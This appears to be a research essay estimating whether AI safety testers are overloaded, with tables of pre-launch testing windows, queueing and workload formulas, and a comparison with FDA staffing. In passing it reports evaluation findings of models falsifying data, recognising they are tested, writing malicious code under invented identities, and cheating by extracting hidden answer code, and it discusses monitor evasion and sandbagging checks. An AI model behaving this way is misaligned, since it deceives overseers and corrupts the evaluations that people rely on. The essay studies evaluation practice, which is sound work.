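At 50 per cent utilisation, a job takes on average twice its working time to complete. At 80 per cent it takes five times as long, and at 95 per cent twenty times. Going from 80 to 95 per cent adds only about 19 per cent more work but quadruples the average completion time, because the team has so few spare hours to clear a backlog. At 100 per cent or more, the backlog keeps growing.

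A fixed launch date limits how long a review can wait. If reviews take five working days on average and the model launches 20 working days after the team receives it, the share of reviews unfinished at launch is e<sup>−(1 − ρ) × 20 ÷ 5</sup>.

| Utilisation | Average time to completion (working days) | Reviews unfinished at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 14% |
| 80% | 25 | 45% |
| 90% | 50 | 67% |
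| 95% | 100 | 82% |

These figures assume that the team keeps working until every review is done. If a company launches on schedule before then, it has to shorten or drop the unfinished tests. This also reduces the backlog for the next model, so every launch can be on time even as the assessments become less thorough.

In real teams, several people can work at once, managers know about most launches in advance, and staff can work late before a deadline, all of which reduce waiting. Releases that come close together increase it. If each assessment takes ten days and one model arrives every 20 days, the team is busy half the time and no model waits. If two models arrive together every 40 days, the team is still busy half the time, but the second model waits ten days for its assessment to start.

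Outside testers are especially likely to face clusters of launches because developers do not coordinate their launch dates. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI launched GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day, 5 February 2026. METR had several models to assess in September. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 under 22 September, the day before METR recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2. METR also assessed Mythos 5.1 that month, during a round of risk assessment work that ran from August to October.

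### Testing windows

Complaints about rushed testing go back at least to 2024. That July, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week before the May launch. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's red teamers had access from early March, about two and a half months before the launch, and continued until late June. Both reports can be true because they describe different kinds of testing.

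In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine its latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that one tester called the change "reckless".

A more specific complaint was about fine-tuning models to test how much they could help with biological weapons, which requires specialised data and outside experts. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI had reportedly done this only for older, less capable models. The o3-mini safety report included such a result for GPT-4o but not for any newer model.

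OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that there was no agreed standard for when to fine-tune. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness, according to Outsource Accelerator. Former employees also objected that OpenAI tested earlier snapshots of its models instead of the final versions. The company said the two were nearly identical.

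The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the change, because OpenAI had to develop much of its testing process for that model. Not every outside tester was limited to days in 2025, either. METR had about three weeks to test o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI was about to launch when the article appeared.

The table lists testing times that developers or outside testers reported for releases in 2025 and 2026. Most of the figures come from miclchen, who used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and spot-checked the results. Some entries show how long testers had access to the model, and others show how long they spent testing it.

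| Release | Outside tester | Stated time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | Three weeks according to METR, 15 days according to OpenAI |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks of testing, with access from four weeks before launch |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Less than a week each |
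| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Apollo Research | 3 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days |

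The two figures for o3 agree if OpenAI counted working days. The times do not decline steadily. METR had about a week for each of its first two releases in the table, three weeks for the next two, and two weeks for Codex-Max and for Mythos 5.1. The two shortest times are from 2026, but they are from different testers, and many testers never state how long they had.

The windows look short by the standard of the EU's Code of Practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Only METR's access to GPT-5 could have lasted that long, because it began 20 business days before the launch.

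A short testing window doesn't show that assessors have too few staff, because the developer chooses both the launch date and the day it hands over the model. Anthropic gave UK AISI an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before launch and described this as "fairly short notice". Anthropic's timetable, rather than the institute's staffing, seems to have set the limit. Records of what testers asked for would settle such cases. The launch schedule was the constraint if testers requested more days and the developer refused, while staffing was the constraint if they had the days but nobody free to use them.

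In June 2025, METR evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models that were already public, without involving their developers. It worked for roughly one day per model on elicitation, which means adjusting the prompts and tools to get the model's best performance. This was less time than it gave some earlier models. Launch pressure cannot explain the difference, but METR may have been short of time or may have considered these models a lower priority.

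Updates may need less testing because they carry less risk. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a "low-risk incremental improvement" on GPT-5, which would justify testing it for two weeks instead of three. But if risk generally determined testing time, the most dangerous models would be tested longest. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level for hacking, yet Apollo had three days to test it. This one case doesn't refute the explanation, since Apollo tests for deception rather than hacking, but Astra does not seem like a minor update.

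Some evidence supports OpenAI's argument about faster tools. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped rule out deliberate underperformance and found many cases of cheating. Apollo ran a single simulated research task 30,000 times in its three days with Astra. Astra falsified data in 17 of the 10,000 ordinary runs and in none of the 20,000 where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do.

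However, Astra mentioned being tested in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. In the system card, OpenAI reports Apollo's view that, given this awareness and the limited testing window, low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence either way. Apollo had plenty of runs but too little time to interpret them. If automation were making up for shorter windows, testers should be able to answer the same questions in fewer days, and here Apollo could not.

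### Incomplete, late and corrected assessments

Tests left undone are a more direct sign of strain than a short testing period because they show what assessors did not have time to cover. UK AISI examined whether other systems could detect misbehaviour by Astra from its reasoning and actions. It finished four tests in which the model answers questions, but not those in which the model works as an agent. The institute therefore knew less about whether Astra could evade monitors in practice. It also said that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

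Staffing may be only part of the reason some tests were unfinished. In UK AISI's long simulated hacking runs, OpenAI's system failed to return up to 80 per cent of the summaries of Astra's reasoning, a technical problem for any monitoring that relies on them. The institute also built a new test for Astra, based on recent cases of models attacking real open-source projects, and found that Astra would write malicious code and invent identities to get it accepted. The institute may have considered this test more urgent than the unfinished ones. It would be easier to tell whether the institute lacked staff or chose other priorities if it published how many staff days went to each test and whether it completed the unfinished ones after launch.

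Testers can also finish a test without getting the most out of the model. METR tested o3 and o4-mini with only simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model plan and use tools. Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as expecting that "more elicitation effort" could produce higher scores. A developer relying on such a result could underestimate what the model can do. The most direct check is to spend another week on elicitation after launch and see whether the score rises. If it hardly changes, the original effort was probably enough.

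Some inconclusive results have little to do with time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how METR treats the cheating:

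| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, relying on scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. An extra month of the same tests would not have resolved how to count the cheating. More staff could have helped by writing tasks that are harder to cheat on, but only if they had started well before the model arrived.

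Saturated tests cause a similar problem. They were the reason Anthropic relied on a staff survey for Opus 4.6, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Developers also leave out some tests by policy. For example, OpenAI uses an ordinary model's test results for its Pro version as well.

Counting caveats in system cards is a poor way to measure strain, because a more candid developer will report more of them. Cautious wording is also not new. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the two government centres were then named, called their findings on o1 "preliminary" and "a partial assessment". A better measure would start with a list of planned tests, fixed before the assessors receive the model. After launch, the developer would mark each test as completed, shortened or dropped, and give the reason. Anthropic gave such a reason for Opus 4.6 when it attributed three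 missing hacking challenges partly to timing. The developer's candour would not change the number of planned tests that staff completed.

Lateness is another sign of a backlog, and METR's reports have become more punctual. It published its report on GPT-4o 86 days after launch, the one on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet 132 days after, and the one on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 39 days after. The reports on GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5 came out on launch day, and the one on GPT-5.6 Sol came out 13 days before the general launch. These dates do not suggest a growing backlog, though METR may be keeping up by testing less. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it concentrated on capabilities instead of alignment, which it considered less important for catastrophic risk at the time.

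METR has also published fewer full evaluation reports. It lists nine for 2025 and two for the first nine months of 2026, not counting its assessments of the Mythos models. The drop could be a sign of overload, but METR was also reviewing developers' own risk assessments, which it thinks can answer questions that tests of a finished model cannot. A late report could also reflect slow approval by the developer rather than slow testing. For example, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol report.

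Corrections also need to be interpreted carefully. The change log for the Astra card has six entries from the first four weeks after launch. Two record new appendices, one explains that OpenAI had updated some alignment tests, and two are clarifications. Only one corrects wrong results, the health benchmark scores, which stayed up for 19 days.

The clarifications may matter more than the wrong scores. Six days after launch, OpenAI expanded its account of the alignment tests' limits, adding that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. This caveat may have been missing at launch because staff were rushed, or OpenAI may have added it in response to readers, which would be a sign of openness. To judge which explanation is right, an outsider would need to know who found each problem and whether the normal pre-launch review had covered that section.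 A company that checks its cards more carefully after launch will find more errors even if its staff don't make more.

### Testimony from employees

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay that *The Atlantic* published on 3 October, Robinson wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from launch to launch without leaving enough room for care.

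Robinson mainly criticized OpenAI's practice of releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards, which the company calls iterative deployment. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow in scale as models become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He gave the break-in at Hugging Face as an example. He called for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, 2026).

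OpenAI responded that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. That may well be true, but it doesn't address the complaint about time, because a company can keep adding safeguards and still give assessors too little time before each launch.

Robinson's account is good evidence that at least one senior employee found the pace too fast for careful work, but weaker evidence that OpenAI has too few assessors. He blamed the culture, which he called "broken". Hiring more people could give each assessor more time per launch, but would not change a policy of finding problems after release. If managers used the extra capacity to launch more often, the staff would be as rushed as before.

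People who resign in protest are also not a representative sample, although they often have less reason to protect the company. One resignation doesn't show that conditions have got worse. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* recounts that Jan Leike, OpenAI's former head of alignment, had left in 2024 after disagreeing with its leaders over safety. By the count used here for R, OpenAI made four launches that year and six in the first seven months of 2026. The complaints were similar even though the release rates were so different, which suggests that disagreement over priorities explains part of them.

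Accounts from current employees and from the companies themselves help correct for this. The *Financial Times* interviewed people who had worked on the tests, and one of those calling for more caution was still a tester. Anthropic acknowledged that staff had used Opus 4.6 to fix its own evaluation software under time pressure. A company has little reason to invent this, so the admission is stronger evidence of strain than a critic's description would be, though it shows only that time was short.

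Asking all assessors the same questions after every release would be more informative than waiting for someone to resign. A confidential survey could cover how many extra hours they worked, which tests they had to cut, and whether a later launch or more colleagues would have helped most. If staffing improved, reports of long hours and cut tests should become less common, but complaints about culture would probably remain.

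The pauses of 2026 can serve as a rougher test. If assessors are falling behind because models arrive too fast, a break in releases should let them complete more of their planned tests on the next model. The comparison would have to account for staff who moved to other work, such as security, during the break. If outside testers still get only three days with a major model after a break of several months, a shortage of assessors is unlikely to be the main reason.

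## Calculating workload per assessor

The workload formula can roughly estimate how fast a team's work is growing, whereas late reports and dropped tests can only show that the team is under strain. Because the formula only multiplies and divides, an analyst who doesn't know a company's actual hours can still use it by entering how many times larger each factor has become. For example, the analyst would enter 2 for an increase from six releases to twelve. The result is also a multiple, so 1 means the work per person has not changed and 2 means it has doubled.

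### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that over a year a company's model releases double, its reviews per model rise to 1.5 times their previous number, and the hours per review rise to 1.3 times their previous level. Before any help from AI, the total work is 2 × 1.5 × 1.3 = 3.9 times what it was. If AI takes over 40 per cent of those hours, people do 3.9 × 0.6 = 2.34 times the original work. If the company also has 1.5 times as many assessors, each has 2.34 ÷ 1.5 = 1.56 times as much work as before.

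The load per person stays level only if the work left for people grows exactly as fast as the staff. Here that means 3.9 × (1 − a) = 1.5, so a is 61.5 per cent. AI would have to take over about 62 per cent of the hours instead of 40. The general rule is:

**Break-even a = 1 − N ÷ (R × V × h)**

The break-even share would be 74 per cent if the company hired nobody and 49 per cent if it doubled its staff. These shares are what remains after subtracting the time people spend checking AI's work. If every 100 hours of automated work needs 25 hours of checking, AI would have to do 82 per cent of the work to save 62 per cent of the hours.

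### An estimate for Anthropic

The table compares 2026 with 2025 for Anthropic, whose assessments are the best documented. The low case uses the values that give the least work per person, so it has the most automation and the fastest hiring.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Source or guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, releases | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 | Low: only launches that beat all Anthropic's earlier models, at their January to July pace. Middle: 12 launches against 6. High: also counts Mythos Preview |
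| V, reviews per model | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | Middle: three Fable and Mythos pairs add 3 reviews to 12 launches. High: a guess that adds reviews before internal use |
| h, hours per review | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | Guesses |
| a, share taken over by AI | 50% | 30% | 10% | Guesses |
| N, assessors | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 | Low: growth of Anthropic's whole staff. High: growth of the wider safety field up to 2025. Middle: a guess between them |
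| **Workload per assessor** | **0.28** | **1.17** | **3.4** | |

Hours per review may not have risen, since some models get lighter assessments. The high value includes an assumed 50% increase from replacing saturated tests and relying more on expert judgement.

The guesses for AI's share are fairly cautious because Anthropic was already using automated audits in 2025, and only work that AI has taken over since then counts towards a. The staff figures assume that assessors hired this year are as productive as experienced ones, which makes all three results somewhat too low.

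In the middle case, each assessor has 17 per cent more work than in 2025. The estimates range from almost three quarters less work to more than three times as much, although either extreme would require all five inputs to be wrong in the same direction. The evidence therefore does not establish whether the workload is rising or falling.

A 17 per cent rise in workload could make reviews take much longer if the team was already busy. If incoming work filled 80 per cent of the assessors' time in 2025, it would now fill 93 per cent. In the simple queueing model, the average review would then take 15 times its working time to complete instead of 5. For a team that started at 50 per cent, the average would rise only from 2 times the working time to 2.4. The formula gives only the change in workload, so an analyst also needs to know how busy the team was at the start.

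### Which input changes the answer most

The next table starts from the middle case and changes one input at a time to its low or high value.

| Input changed | Result with low-case value | Result with high-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | 0.84 | 1.62 |
| Share taken over by AI | 0.83 | 1.50 |
| Releases | 0.82 | 1.28 |
| Reviews per model | 0.93 | 1.40 |
| Hours per review | 0.97 | 1.46 |

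Staff growth affects the estimated workload per assessor most, closely followed by the share of the work that AI has taken over. But changing any one of the five inputs can turn the increase in workload into a decrease. The middle case uses a guess that AI has taken over 30 per cent of the work. If the share were 40 per cent, workload per assessor would stay the same.

The order of the top two inputs, staff and AI's share, is also uncertain, because the range for staff has some evidence at both ends but the range for AI's share is a guess. If AI had taken on 75 per cent of the hours, the middle result would fall to 0.42 and AI's share would become the most important input by far.

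Anthropic could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing its number of full-time-equivalent assessors at the end of each year, which would reveal nothing about how its models work. Measuring AI's share of the work would take more effort, because someone would have to record how long people spend on each task and on checking AI's output.

### Counting the same work twice

An analyst can easily count the same work under two factors. For example, Anthropic's tests of Fable 5's safeguards appear in the card that Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5, and the middle case counts them as a separate review under V. If the analyst also raises h because the shared card covers more safeguards, the same hours are counted twice. Leaving the extra reviews out of V lowers the middle result from 1.17 to 0.93, so this mistake alone could make a falling load look like a rising one.

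The best way to avoid counting work twice is to list each test, trial and report once and decide which review it belongs to before multiplying anything. Some work will belong to more than one review. For example, Anthropic relied partly on its assessment of Fable 5 to judge the risks of Opus 5.

Treating pages as hours can cause an even larger error. Anthropic's cards grew in length by a factor of 2.7 between May 2025 and June 2026, and using that figure for h would give a middle result of 2.6 instead of 1.17.

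### How the FDA turns drug applications into staff

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had a similar problem for decades, because it has to review applications for new prescription drugs but companies decide how many to submit. Since 1992, Congress has let the agency charge them fees, and in return the FDA commits to finishing reviews on time. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) set the fee for an application with clinical data at $4.68 million for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. Annual fees on approved drugs bring in four times as much as application fees, so most of the fee income does not depend on how many applications arrive that year.

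The FDA's first method had similar weaknesses to an estimate based on launches and page counts. From fiscal year 2003, the agency adjusted its fees according to the number of submissions. In 2007 it added a factor for review complexity, then dropped it because it did not work as intended. Eastern Research Group's *Evaluation of FDA Resource Capacity Planning for PDUFA, BsUFA and GDUFA* (2025), which the FDA commissioned, criticises the old method for being backward-looking and for using submissions instead of hours worked.

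Since fiscal year 2021, the FDA has used a method with four steps:

1. Analysts forecast how many submissions of each type will arrive in the next fiscal year.
2. They multiply each forecast by the average hours that staff spent on a submission of that type over the past three years. They divide the total by 2,080 hours, a full-time year, and add time for support work such as training and leave. Then they subtract the staff the agency already has, allowing for planned hiring and departures.
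3. Managers adjust the result after considering how many people the agency can hire and whether it already has the money.
4. The FDA multiplies the approved number of posts by the full cost of each and adds the total to the fees it collects.

Published data allow a calculation of hours per application for one type of submission. In fiscal year 2024, the FDA's main drug centre counted 115 original applications, and its staff recorded 632,827 hours on this type of work. That is about 5,500 hours per application, or 2.6 years of one person's work. The figure is approximate because staff may work on an application in a different year from when it arrived. The FDA forecast 127 applications for 2026, and the additional 12 would require about 32 more full-time staff, not counting support work.

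The time records also show work that a count of applications would miss. Drugs still in clinical trials took up 48 per cent of the review hours used in the method, twice the share of original applications. A count of AI launches would similarly miss work on models that haven't launched. The hours used in the FDA's method were only 38 per cent of all the hours the centre's staff recorded for the prescription drug programme. The rest went to leave, training, research, policy and other work. An AI company that assumes its assessors spend all their time on reviews would badly overestimate how many reviews they can do.

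### Weaknesses of the FDA's method

The FDA does not always approve as many new posts as its workload formula calls for. For fiscal year 2021, the formula called for about 328 more posts at the agency's two drug review centres, and managers approved 42. At the larger centre, they cut the number from 265.5 to 13. Pink Sheet's *PDUFA Needs More Than 300 Additional FTEs* reported that funding all the posts would have cost another $98.7 million in fees, and that managers made the cut partly because the agency's ability to hire was limited. In 13 such decisions from 2021 to 2024, managers approved more posts than the formula called for only once, when they rounded 9.4 up to 10.

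The forecasts are also less reliable when there are few submissions. In Eastern Research Group's data, the staffing forecasts for biosimilars, which are near-copies of biological medicines, were 18 per cent too low in 2023 and 24 per cent too low in 2024, although the consultancy says the forecasts came within 10 per cent of the actual values every year for all three drug programmes it studied. It blames the biosimilar errors on the small number of submissions and a lack of past data. An AI company with a dozen launches a year would have the same difficulty, and its models change faster than medicines do.

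Time records can also understate the work required, because they measure only the hours staff spent. If reviewers rush because they are short of time, the average falls and the next staffing forecast will be too low. The same would happen if an AI company dropped tests to meet a launch date.

Finally, the agency may have money for staff but be unable to hire them. FDA's *Five-Year Financial Plan* shows that in fiscal year 2025 the agency made 24 of the 82 hires it had planned for new commitments. It ended the year with $414 million in unspent fees, about $79 million of which it could not legally spend. The workload adjustment fell from $23.9 million in 2024 to $1.5 million in 2025 and zero in 2026. The FDA said it could pay for any additional staff from the fees it already expected to collect, so the zero does not mean that the work had stopped growing.

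The FDA's draft terms for 2028 to 2032 address some of these problems. The agency acknowledges "high attrition" among staff and promises regular staffing updates, according to *FDA Releases Draft GDUFA, PDUFA Commitment Letters* (Brossi, Werner and Klock, 2026). It also commits to an outside evaluation of how the programme operates and to publishing its reasons for fee adjustment decisions. Congress still has to approve the terms.

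### Records needed to copy the method

A developer or government tester could use the same method if it kept these records:

- **Reviews:** every model, update and product that assessors examined, including those never released, with the dates they received it and finished.
- **Staff hours:** time spent on each review, divided into building tests, running them, reading transcripts, checking AI's work, writing and hosting outsiders. Contractors and borrowed employees should record their hours too.
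- **Shared work:** hours that served several reviews, and a rule for dividing them.
- **Unfinished work:** tests that assessors planned but shortened or dropped, with an estimate of the hours these would have taken.
- **Available staff:** arrivals, departures, transfers, leave and training time.
- **Forecasts:** expected reviews and hours for the coming year, for comparison with what happened.

A government tester should also record how long it had access to each model and which requests for testing it turned down. Without a record of the refusals, an overloaded tester would appear to have a steady workload.

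Assessors should record their time all year. FDA staff used to record theirs for only eight weeks a year, and a sample that short could easily miss a major model launch. They now have to enter their hours by the end of each two-week pay period, which seems manageable for assessors too. According to FDA's *Resource Capacity Planning and Modernized Time Reporting*, the new system began in 2018 at one drug review centre and in 2019 at the other. The agency started using the data to set fees only two or three years later.

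Companies that worry about revealing how they test their models could keep the detailed records private and publish each year's figures only as multiples of the first year's. Outsiders could then calculate how workload per assessor has changed without learning what any test contains.

### What a rising load means for hiring

In the middle case for Anthropic, the work left for people is 2.1 times what it was in 2025. A team of 100 would need to grow to 210 to keep the workload per person the same, but would have 180. In the high case, it would need about 446 people and have 130. Because new assessors take months to become fully productive, the company would have to hire them well before the work increases.

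New tasks raise the demand for labour, which economists call the "reinstatement effect" (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019, *Automation and New Tasks*). It counteracts the displacement effect, in which machines take over tasks that people used to do. One new task in safety assessment is testing whether an agent obeys its limits over a long series of tasks, but AI already runs much of the testing.

However, required work creates jobs only if someone pays for them. Anthropic can easily afford to, since it has $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Even if it paid $850,000 each, the top of the salary range it has advertised for its Frontier Red Team, the 30 more people it needs in the middle case would cost $25.5 million a year. If it doesn't hire them, the reason is more likely to be a shortage of qualified people or a decision to spend the money elsewhere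 than a lack of money. Government testers have less choice when they have to pay for new work from existing budgets, as they do under the American executive order on model testing.
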